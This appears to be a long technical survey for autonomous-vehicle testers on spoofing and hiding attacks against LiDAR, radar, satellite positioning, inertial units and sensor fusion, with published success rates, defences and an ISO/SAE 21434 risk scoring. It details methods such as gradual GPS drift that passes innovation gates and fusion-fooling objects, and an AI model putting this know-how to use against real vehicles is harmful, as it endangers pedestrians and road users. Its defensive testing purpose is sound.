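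Until recently, physical tests of LiDAR spoofing attacks involved stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested them at up to 60 km/h and from 110 metres. On a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The attack equipment stood at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and automatically tracked the LiDAR. The team made four runs at each of six speeds.

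The flooding attack also worked against a recent LiDAR that randomises its timing. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian nearly every time at most of these distances. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

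In the test at 40 km/h, which is close to the delivery vehicle's speed, the attack succeeded every time beyond 20 metres and 76 per cent of the time between 20 and 10 metres. The delivery vehicle would travel from 20 to 10 metres in ten cycles. If each cycle were independent, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would have only about a 9 per cent chance of confirming the pedestrian from LiDAR data before the vehicle had to brake. The camera and radar could still satisfy the two-of-three rule.

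Newer LiDARs have two features that make these attacks harder. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires, which prevents an attacker from synchronising false pulses. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejects returns that don't have the right gap. On two of the three fingerprinting LiDARs that Sato and colleagues examined, the flooding attack removed at most about 20 per cent of the points. The third model's fingerprint was too simple to offer much protection.

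The team then designed an adaptive attack, meaning one built to beat a known defence. It used partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing. In an indoor test, it removed 96 to 100 per cent of the points within a limited field of view. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres away 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds.

At 60 km/h, the adaptive attack on a moving car hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. At that range, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of measurements even without an attack, so the test does not clearly show that the attack had any effect there. The strongest results come from beyond 50 metres, where the detector never missed the pedestrian until the attack began.

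Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it, although it had stopped 7 metres short without the attack. At 15 km/h, a phantom wall made it stop for as long as the attack lasted. These are system-level effects, but they were shown at very low speeds and with an older LiDAR that has a predictable scan. The researchers did not test a self-driving vehicle at 60 km/h. Their equipment was expensive, and it could aim only from side to side, so it needed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height.

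Adding a convincing object close to the vehicle is particularly hard because real objects nearby produce dense clusters of points. Zhang and colleagues judge that creating a phantom within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. Fog, heavy rain and snow weaken the attacker's laser as well as the LiDAR's own.

Some vehicles also use LiDAR to locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. False points can spoil the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of 4.2 metres or more, which exceeds the width of a typical lane, in real-world tests of three common algorithms. Streets and rooms with many distinctive features are harder to attack because the genuine points outweigh the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made attacks in such places more successful by changing the false points over time. They also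 proposed a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate of movement with the inertial unit's. It detected the attacks they tried and reduced the position error, but it may not work against an attacker who can also disturb the inertial unit.

Manufacturers introduced timing randomisation and fingerprinting to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and security was a side effect. A more complex fingerprint would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance. Sato and colleagues expect the scattered points from a flooding attack to be easy to detect, but they did not build a detector to test this.

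### Radar

Car radars transmit a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × rate at which the chirp's frequency rises)

Small changes between successive echoes give the object's speed. The radar processes any signal with the right shape as an echo of its own chirp. An attacker who transmits matching chirps can therefore create a false object, setting its distance by choosing the delay and its speed by varying the delay from chirp to chirp. The attacker can also hide a real object by drowning out its echo. This takes relatively little power, because the radar's signal weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, whereas the attacker's signal travels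 only one way.

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, describes road experiments with a Lincoln MKZ research vehicle in which researchers used false radar signals in five scenarios, including emergency braking, lane changes and cruise control. Another team had tested radar attacks on a Tesla Model S. These tests show that radar spoofing can work outside the laboratory, but no radar study reports success rates by speed and distance in as much detail as the LiDAR study. Khan and colleagues also found that radar attacks have been studied much less thoroughly than attacks on cameras and LiDAR.

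According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know a radar's settings beforehand can estimate them by listening to several chirps and then predict the next ones. Some attacks use no transmitter, only specially structured reflective tags that make a false object appear or a real one vanish. Making a false object appear briefly is easier than making one move smoothly across the radar's view, which requires a long sequence of well-timed signals. Faking an object's direction requires precise control of the signal's angle.

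Varying the radar's chirps unpredictably can protect it, because a copied signal no longer matches. Zhang and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attackers can undermine defences of this kind, although their example is from LiDAR. A tester should therefore ask the manufacturer whether anyone has tried to defeat the feature or only checked that it reduces interference between cars.

### Satellite positioning

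Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its location and correct its clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the receiver generally accepts the strongest one in the right format.

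Jamming makes a positioning receiver lose its position, while spoofing makes it report a wrong position and still appear to work normally. A careful attacker starts with false signals that match the real ones, slowly increases their power until the receiver follows them, and then shifts the position. This avoids a sudden jump in position that the vehicle would detect.

Positioning is the only one of these sensors with extensive evidence from real use. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to figures from the shipping intelligence firm Windward reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 7 March the daily number of ships affected had passed 1,650, according to *GPS Jamming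 Explained* (Shukla, 2026).

Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (RNTF, 2026) identifies a Russian naval ship as the likely source of interference that affected aircraft in the Netherlands on 9 November. Goward also writes for RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation.

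Aircraft had faced the problem for years by then. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. India's government confirmed 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, Shukla reports. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, cites a United Nations estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose 500 per cent between January and August 2024.

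These figures show that interference is common, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. For the war's first days, Windward counted 1,100 affected ships in one day, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 up to 3 March, which suggests that the two firms were measuring different things. Many counts also combine jamming with spoofing. Armed forces were trying to stop drones and missiles, so most of the affected ships and aircraft were not the targets.

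A delivery company may learn more from a smaller case that Kassas mentions in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, in which thieves used spoofing in a highway robbery of tequila worth $1 million. He also mentions reports linking groundings and collisions at sea in 2024 and 2025 to interference. Crews on ships and aircraft can notice an impossible position and use other instruments, but a driverless vehicle has to do this in software.

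An attacker using false satellite signals can send a vehicle to the wrong street more easily than move it precisely into the wrong lane. Zhang and colleagues put the attacker's usual precision at several metres, or about a metre at best. Vehicles that combine satellite positioning with other sensors are harder to mislead, and the attacker must transmit the false signal continuously.

Receivers can counter spoofing by comparing signals at several antennas or by checking each new position against the inertial unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such measures make spoofing harder but do not prevent it entirely. Kassas and other engineers are developing receivers that calculate their position from unrelated radio signals, such as those from communications satellites, but these receivers are not yet a standard backup. The events of 2026 suggest that many receivers in service have no adequate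 defence.

### Inertial units

An inertial unit contains tiny masses on springs, etched into a chip. When the vehicle accelerates or turns, the masses shift, and the chip measures by how much. The unit assumes that only the vehicle's motion can move them, but sound at the right pitch makes them vibrate too. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of attacks on virtual-reality headsets, expresses the reading of an accelerometer as

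measured acceleration = true acceleration + A₀ × acceleration caused by sound

where A₀ describes how much the sound weakens on its way to the chip.

A rapid vibration should average out to zero, but two flaws can prevent this. The chip may take readings too seldom to follow the vibration, so a fast oscillation looks like a slow or steady movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. The chip's amplifier may also distort a strong vibration into a constant false reading. If nothing corrects it, a constant false acceleration of just 0.1 m/s² causes a position error of 5 metres after 10 seconds. The satellite receiver would normally correct the delivery vehicle's estimate, but not if someone were jamming it.

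Drones are more exposed than road vehicles because they use inertial data to stay level, and their flight controllers may run 400 times a second. But most of the evidence comes from parts and small devices. The earlier attacks that *Banshee* compares were tested on a toy car, smartphones and drone controllers. Zhang and colleagues consider the practical threat limited because the sound source has to be close and well aimed, and because background noise, the vehicle's casing and the unit's mounting affect the result.

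The usual defences are to insulate the inertial unit from sound and to filter out readings that don't fit a model of the vehicle's motion. Some drone controllers contain several inertial units that resonate at different pitches, so one tone is unlikely to disturb them all. An attacker could use several tones, so a test of this defence should include that case.

### A summary for testers

The table sets out the main attacks on single sensors. "Access" means what the attacker needs at the time of the attack.

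| Sensor | Attack | Access needed | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Printed patch that hides a person | Place the patch on the person | 20 trials per setting in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Strongest at only 1 to 1.5 m |
| Camera | Printed poster that creates a phantom | Place the poster on the road | Physical test in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* | Detector trained by the researchers; best at 9 to 10 m |
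| Camera | Projected or infrared light | Clear line to the camera or the scene | Physical demonstrations reviewed by Zhang and colleagues | Daylight, filters and aiming |
| Camera | Sound that blurs the image or moves the mount | Sound source close to the camera | Commercial drone in *Banshee* | Short range; little evidence from road vehicles |
| LiDAR | Added points | Clear line to the sensor; knowledge of its scan | Self-driving vehicle stopped at 15 km/h by Sato and colleagues | Timing randomisation |
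| LiDAR | Removed points | Clear line to the sensor | At least 96% success at 60 km/h, down to 20 m, by Sato and colleagues | Costly equipment; flat, straight road; collision shown only at 5 km/h |
| LiDAR used for positioning | False points that spoil scan matching | Clear line to the sensor | Errors of 4.2 m or more in *SLAMSpoof* | Checks against the inertial unit |
| Radar | False or hidden objects | Radio range, or a reflective tag nearby | Road tests described in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* | Precise timing; few measured success rates |
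| Satellite receiver | Jamming or spoofing | Radio range | More than 1,100 ships affected in one day, reported by Hunt | Poor precision; checks against other sensors |
| Inertial unit | Sound that creates false motion | Sound source close to the unit | Tests on small devices compared in *Banshee* | Distance, casing and mounting |

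## How attacks get through sensor fusion

If a laser hides a pedestrian from the delivery vehicle's LiDAR, the fusion system can still detect the pedestrian using the camera and radar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption behind using fusion as a defence: if at least one sensor escapes the attack, a fusion method could in principle rely on that sensor and reach the right answer. Simple attacks tend to fail for this reason. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), attacks that added false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some camera-LiDAR fusion systems.

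A real vehicle uses one fusion method, which may not rely on the sensor that is still correct, and some attacks affect several sensors at once. Researchers have studied attacks on fusion less than attacks on single sensors. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 studies in their review test attacks on fusion.

### How much redundancy is worth

Suppose each of the delivery vehicle's three obstacle sensors misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of encounters, independently of the others. By the same calculation as before, the two-of-three rule then fails with probability

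3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7 per cent, or one-seventh of the rate for a single sensor. Now suppose that in 2 per cent of encounters an attacker's object hides the pedestrian from all three sensors. The vehicle misses the pedestrian in all of those encounters and in 0.7 per cent of the rest:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 0.027

The miss rate rises to 2.7 per cent, almost four times what it was. Better sensors barely help, because even if each one missed only 1 per cent of pedestrians, the overall miss rate would still be just over 2 per cent. A fourth sensor would help only if the object did not fool it too.

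Changing the voting rule to accept an obstacle that only one sensor reports would limit misses from independent errors to about 1 encounter in 8,000, but a phantom in any one sensor would then stop the vehicle. If each sensor independently reported a phantom in 1 per cent of encounters, the vehicle would stop needlessly in about 3 per cent of them, compared with at most 0.03 per cent under the two-of-three rule.

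### One object that hides from several sensors

Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would fool a camera and a LiDAR together. They changed the object's shape because this alters both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points, whereas a sticker hardly affects the LiDAR. They took computer models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted their surfaces until the fusion software no longer detected them. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

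Researchers tested an attack using three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes, with the fusion software from Autoware and from Baidu Apollo, another open-source driving system. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Objects designed for one fusion method also fooled another about 75 per cent of the time. In simulation, a vehicle running Apollo hit a cone altered for the attack in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

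The physical evidence is weaker. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested both sensors together only in a miniature scene, where the object escaped detection 85 to 90 per cent of the time. They also assumed white-box knowledge of the fusion software. The object hides only itself, so this attack would make the delivery vehicle hit an obstacle the attacker placed but would not hide a pedestrian. The vehicle's radar might still detect the obstacle, but the two-of-three rule requires a second sensor to detect it too.

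*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on radar as well as cameras and LiDAR. The researchers covered pieces of cardboard with metal foil and a printed colour pattern. The pattern misleads the camera's detector, the foil deflects radar waves away from the receiver, and the position of the boards changes the LiDAR's point cloud in a way that misleads its detector. Two drones held two boards, with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre, near a parked car. The researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ test vehicle towards the car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres.

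Without the boards, each sensor detected the car in at least 97 per cent of frames. With them, the LiDAR detected it in 4 per cent, the camera in 7 per cent and the radar in none. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if all three sensors missed the car, which is a stricter test than the two-of-three rule, and it succeeded in 90 per cent of 351 frames. It worked about equally well at speeds from 8 to 32 km/h. Boards disguised as advertising on the parked car gave similar results without drones.

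The delivery vehicle has to start braking 10 metres before an obstacle, so the distance at which the sensors detect the car matters more than the average. In these tests, no sensor detected the car from beyond 15 metres. Between 15 and 10 metres, only the LiDAR detected it, in 5 per cent of frames. One sensor is not enough under the two-of-three rule, so the delivery vehicle would not have registered the car in time.

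This is strong evidence that one kind of object can defeat three real sensors at a useful distance, but it does not demonstrate a crash. To estimate the consequences, Zhu and colleagues fed the detection results into Apollo's planning software. The software stopped 8 metres short of the car without the attack and collided with it in both test scenes with the attack. The attacker also had full knowledge of the system and designed the boards for a chosen place and target. The camera and LiDAR detectors date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may react differently. A 2026 poster by Zhu and colleagues presents the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

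### False data that agrees with another sensor

An attacker who can reach only one sensor can try to make its false data match another sensor's real data. Hallyburton and colleagues did this with LiDAR. A camera image does not record distance, so a box drawn around a car in the image could correspond to a car at any distance along the same line of sight. The space covered by the box is a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens with distance. If the attacker places false LiDAR points inside the frustum, the points appear to match the camera image.

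The delivery vehicle has this weakness because it matches LiDAR and camera boxes by their overlap in the image. Suppose it requires an overlap of at least 50 per cent, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. If the LiDAR reports a pedestrian of the right size in the right direction but at the wrong distance, one box sits inside the other and

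overlap = (shorter distance / longer distance)²

For a pedestrian 30 metres away, this test accepts any LiDAR distance from 21 to 42 metres. If the attacker kept the reported distance at 1.41 times the true distance, the vehicle would start braking when the pedestrian was 7.1 metres away instead of 10, and would hit them at about 5.4 metres per second. The radar measures distance directly, so its reading would differ from the LiDAR's, but this could reveal the attack only if the software compares the distances as well as the boxes.

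Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack on eight perception systems, three using LiDAR alone and five combining it with a camera. All eight were vulnerable. The attack could create false objects, hide real ones or shift their positions. The attacker needed to know only the approximate position of a real object, and nothing about the software. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like the outline of a car.

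Most of this evidence comes from false points added to recorded data, but the researchers also showed that existing equipment could produce the attack. In simulation, false points that persisted over many frames misled Apollo's tracking and control. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the attack got past three defences designed to detect false LiDAR objects. One looks for laser points that appear to pass through a supposedly solid object, and another checks whether the object casts a realistic shadow in the point cloud.

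A more demanding attack creates the same phantom object in two sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an infrared projection that deceives the camera and false signals that deceive the LiDAR. Both placed an object at the same point 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted 342 of 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the phantom cars and 83 per cent of the phantom pedestrians.

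That figure describes what happens after both sensors have been deceived. The researchers inserted the images and points digitally and built no attack equipment. A real attacker would have to estimate the relative positions of the two sensors, keep both signals on target as the vehicle moved and deliver them within the same processing cycle. The detector's average confidence in the phantom pedestrians it accepted was 0.56, just above the 0.5 threshold, so a slightly higher threshold might have rejected many of them. Hallyburton and colleagues class PointPillars, the detector at the end of the simulated pipeline, as LiDAR-only, so the false LiDAR points may have contributed more to the result than the agreement between the sensors.

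### Attacks through the camera alone

In late fusion, a camera that misses a pedestrian loses one vote. In mid-level fusion, false camera data can also corrupt the information from the LiDAR. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain this with a small example in which two camera features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features, b₁, b₂ and b₃, combine into fused features:

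cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

The network learned the weights w in training. If a printed patch changes a₁ by an amount Δ, each fused feature changes by wᵢ₁Δ, even though the LiDAR data is correct. Later layers of the network receive only the fused features, and the sum does not compare one sensor with the other.

Cheng and colleagues tested five camera-LiDAR models on a dataset recorded by driverless vehicles. Two of the models were sensitive to changes anywhere in the image, so a patch on the road or a wall could hide objects near it. This attack cut their mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The other three models were sensitive mainly to changes on the object itself. A patch attached to the target worked on all five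 models and reduced the average confidence in that target from 0.727 to 0.151.

With white-box access, the attacker defeated the models through the camera alone, even though LiDAR normally contributes more to detection in such models.

### The camera-radar comparison

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, compares how much damage an attacker can do through the camera and through the radar. The researchers fed five existing models altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to every part of the scene.

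The study changed the front camera's images in eight ways: three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. It changed the radar data in three ways: wrong distances, missing points and added false points. The attacks needed no knowledge of the models, and the study increased the strength of each one in steps.

The table shows the effect of the strongest version of four of these attacks, measured as the change in mean average precision for the detection models and the change in average distance error for the distance models.

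| Model | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points missing | 50% more radar points, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (detection) | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (distance error) | +116% and +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error) | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (distance error) | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

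The table gives both sets of camera results that the study reports for RC-PDA. The models' scores on unaltered data differ between the camera and radar experiments, so the percentages are a better comparison than the raw scores.

Even the weakest vertical blur reduced RADIANT's precision by 20 per cent and increased Cam&mmWave's distance error by 251 per cent. Medium-strength blur had close to the maximum effect on both models.

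The researchers attribute the asymmetry to how these models use radar. Camera images are dense, while radar returns are sparse. The detection models usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, so they discard many false points before fusion. They also give less weight to radar points that seem unreliable, but they don't check camera data in a comparable way. The distance models use radar measurements more directly, so false radar distances affected them more.

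Radar attacks may still be harmful despite these results. The study tested only attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, not attacks meant to hide a particular pedestrian or create a convincing phantom car. It also excluded simultaneous attacks on both sensors. A false radar object that matches a false camera object might pass the filter that protected these models.

The camera results may understate the danger in front of the vehicle. Under several different attacks, both detection models lost about a quarter of their precision and then got no worse. Since the attacks altered only the front camera's images, the remaining score may come largely from objects that other cameras captured. A test for the delivery vehicle should therefore report results separately for the lane ahead.

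### Slow drift in the estimated position

The delivery vehicle's position filter tests the innovation of each satellite reading, just as its tracker does for obstacles. For a position on a flat map, with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, this check, called an innovation gate, accepts a reading when

(x² + y²) / σ² ≤ 9.21

where x and y are the two parts of the innovation and 9.21 is again the 99 per cent threshold. If σ is 0.5 metres, the gate accepts innovations of up to 0.5 × √9.21, or 1.52 metres. A false position 1.5 metres to one side scores 9.0 and passes. A sudden jump of 3 metres scores 36 and fails.

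After accepting a reading, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the innovation. This fraction is called the gain:

new estimate = prediction + gain × innovation

With a gain of 0.2, a 1.5-metre innovation moves the estimate by 0.3 metres. If the false position stayed where it was, the error would level off at 1.5 metres. To prevent this, an attacker can move the false position another 0.3 metres after each update, keeping it 1.5 metres ahead of the estimate. Every innovation passes the gate, and after ten updates the estimate is wrong by 3 metres. With one satellite reading a second, this takes ten seconds. Sensor noise would push some of these readings over the threshold, so a careful attacker would use smaller steps and take longer.

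*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how the drone software PX4 ignores a reading that fails its gate and treats a long run of failures as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. A slow drift causes no such run because the gate accepts each reading. Detecting it requires a monitor that adds up small errors over time.

Other sensors should pull the estimate back towards the true position. Suppose the delivery vehicle also finds its position by matching LiDAR scans to a map, and five correct LiDAR positions arrive between satellite readings. If each has a gain of 0.2, together they remove about two-thirds of the error, and the attack never moves the estimate by more than about 0.45 metres. If the LiDAR matching becomes less certain and its gain falls to 0.05, the error can reach 1.3 metres. The inertial unit can't remove this kind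 of error because it measures motion, not position.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found that Apollo's position filter usually resisted false satellite positions but sometimes failed to. They took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched each ten-second window for the most harmful series of false positions. In 76 per cent of the windows, even the best attack could not shift the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to send the car off a local road. The LiDAR corrections usually arrived in time. But in 14 per cent of the windows, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially.

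In those windows the filter assigned high uncertainty to its own estimate and to the LiDAR positions, so it gave the false satellite readings more weight. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the correct LiDAR positions looked like outliers and the gate rejected them. The researchers call this a take-over, because the false source then controls the estimate. When they repeated the search with artificial data without sensor noise, the largest error was less than 8 centimetres. A tester who uses clean simulated data could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter is safe.

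The FusionRipper attack exploits periods when the fusion filter is vulnerable. The attacker follows the target vehicle and transmits a small, constant position error. If the vehicle starts to drift within its lane, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, so the attacker rapidly increases the error. The vehicle then moves in the opposite direction to the error. For example, if the filter wrongly places the vehicle to the right of the lane's centre, the controller steers left.

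On six recordings, with attacks of up to two minutes, FusionRipper caused enough error to leave the road at least 97 per cent of the time and to enter the oncoming lane at least 91.3 per cent of the time. On the recording used for comparison, random false positions succeeded in only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent of attempts, respectively. FusionRipper's rates are for the best attack settings for each recording. When the researchers chose the settings in advance from other recordings, its success fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent.

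In simulation, the attack made a vehicle running the complete Apollo system hit a barrier or a stop sign. The researchers did not test it on a real vehicle, and they assumed that the attacker could track the target precisely while following it. They also used versions of Apollo that are now more than six years old. But the weakness comes from the filter's general design, so a newer product needs its own test.

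A drone's own movements can create periods when its sensor fusion is easier to attack. *SSD* (2025) explains that manoeuvres can raise the filter's gain on satellite readings, which gives a false position more influence on the position estimate. Tests run only in steady flight would miss this.

### Which designs depend too much on one sensor

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor influences seven fusion designs. They changed the position, colour and angle of their boards separately, because each property mainly affects one sensor, and measured how much the final detection confidence changed. In the table, "cascaded" means that detections from one sensor determine which parts of the other sensors' data the software searches.

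| Design | Point of fusion | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Mid-level | 19% | 81% | Not used |
| CRFNet | Mid-level | 77% | Not used | 23% |
| Radarnet | Mid-level | Not used | 90% | 10% |
| LFusion | Mid-level | 31% | Not used | 69% |
| RRPN | Cascaded | 1% | Not used | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 72% | 19% | 9% |

Only the late-fusion design relied on its sensors about equally. RRPN is an extreme case because it searches the camera image only where the radar has found something, so an attacker who hides a car from the radar also stops the software from looking for it in the image. The October 2026 study found that camera-radar models depend mainly on the camera, but RRPN and LFusion depend mainly on radar. A team therefore has to measure how much its own design relies on each sensor. Low reliance on a sensor doesn't prove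 that the design is safe from attacks on that sensor, as the camera-only attacks by Cheng and colleagues showed.

### What weighting and gating can repair

Engineers can limit how much any one sensor influences the result. Suppose the radar correctly places a pedestrian at 30 metres with a standard error of 1 metre, while an attack makes the camera report 50 metres with a claimed standard error of 0.5 metres. A weighted average that trusts those claims gives

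(30 × 0.25 + 50 × 1) / 1.25 = 46 metres

If the software never credits the camera with a standard error below 3 metres, whatever it claims, the result is

(30 × 9 + 50 × 1) / 10 = 32 metres

The limit removes most of the error because the attacker can no longer gain influence by making the camera overconfident.

As a further step, the October 2026 study proposes a gate between sensors that divides the difference between their two distance estimates by the sum of the estimates' standard errors. With the 3-metre limit, the attacked camera scores 20 / 4, or 5. A camera reading of 34 metres without an attack would score 1. A high score shows that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong. The study suggests comparing each sensor with a prediction from earlier frames, then reducing the weight of the one that fits worse. In severe cases, the system would use only the other sensor. The study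 does not test this design, and a slow attack could also corrupt the prediction.

If the software uses the middle of three distance readings, one false reading cannot move the result outside the range of the other two, but two false readings that agree determine the result. No weighting or gating rule can recover a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed. To defend against their own boards, Zhu and colleagues retrained the detectors to be less sensitive to objects in the most harmful positions, but the attack still succeeded about half the time.

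The vehicle's response can make up for some of this uncertainty. The delivery vehicle could slow to 5 metres per second when one sensor reports an obstacle, and make an emergency stop only when two agree. Slowing would cut its stopping distance from 10 metres to 2.5 before the second detection arrived. An attacker who faked an obstacle on one sensor could still delay deliveries, but could not cause an emergency stop.

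Tightening the gate gives positioning only limited protection. A gate that keeps 95 per cent of genuine readings would still accept a 1.2-metre innovation and let the estimate drift by 0.24 metres per update, while rejecting five times as many genuine readings as the looser gate. A lower gain slows the drift but also slows the correction of ordinary errors. A better defence is to stop any one source from dominating the estimate. When the satellite and LiDAR positions disagree, the filter can give both less weight and check them against a source that neither has influenced.

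Shen and colleagues suggest using the camera to check whether the vehicle is still in its lane. The check would have to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker might target the camera too. Even if the check detected every attack, it would not reveal the vehicle's true position, and the vehicle might have to stop in traffic.

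## Ranking threats and turning them into test requirements

The delivery vehicle's attack surface table has 11 rows, and each could lead to dozens of tests. A team with a few weeks on a test track has to decide which to run first. For this decision, the vehicle industry usually refers to ISO/SAE 21434, an international cybersecurity standard that sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). United Nations Regulation No. 155 separately requires a risk assessment for approval of a new vehicle type.

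### Impact and feasibility

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team lists the assets, works out how an attacker could compromise each one, rates the impact, traces the possible attack paths and rates the feasibility of each. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The team already has the assets and paths from the system map and attack trees, so it now needs to add the ratings.

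The team rates the impact of each attack in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each rating is negligible, moderate, major or severe, and depends on the attack's consequences, not its sophistication. If the delivery vehicle drives through a stop sign, the safety impact is severe because a cyclist could die, while the privacy impact is negligible. If a thief copies the recorded street images, the privacy impact might be severe and the safety impact negligible.

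The standard does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
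| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several custom-built items 9 |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. Feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. If several paths lead to the same result, the team can use the rating of the easiest one. Rating a whole attack tree at once is often unreliable, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which describes a tool that scores each attack method separately and carries the scores up the tree.

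The standard's example risk matrix then combines the two ratings. For severe impact, the risk value is 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. For major impact, each value is one lower.

### Scoring three threats

In the first of three threats to the delivery vehicle, someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the vehicle misreads it. The two-of-three rule offers no protection, because only the camera can read signs. The attacker needs about a week to design the pattern, some skill in machine learning, a printer and a few minutes alone with the sign.

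The second threat is slow position spoofing that makes the vehicle steer out of its lane. The attack takes perhaps a month of preparation, expert knowledge of radio and navigation, specialised equipment and a way to stay within range of the moving vehicle.

In the third, an intruder enters the operator's network and replaces the obstacle detector in the next software update with one that ignores some pedestrians. The intruder also has to get the update signed. An expert might need up to six months and some restricted information about the operator's systems.

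| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Slow position spoofing | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Tampered model update | 17 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 30 | Very low | Severe | 2 |

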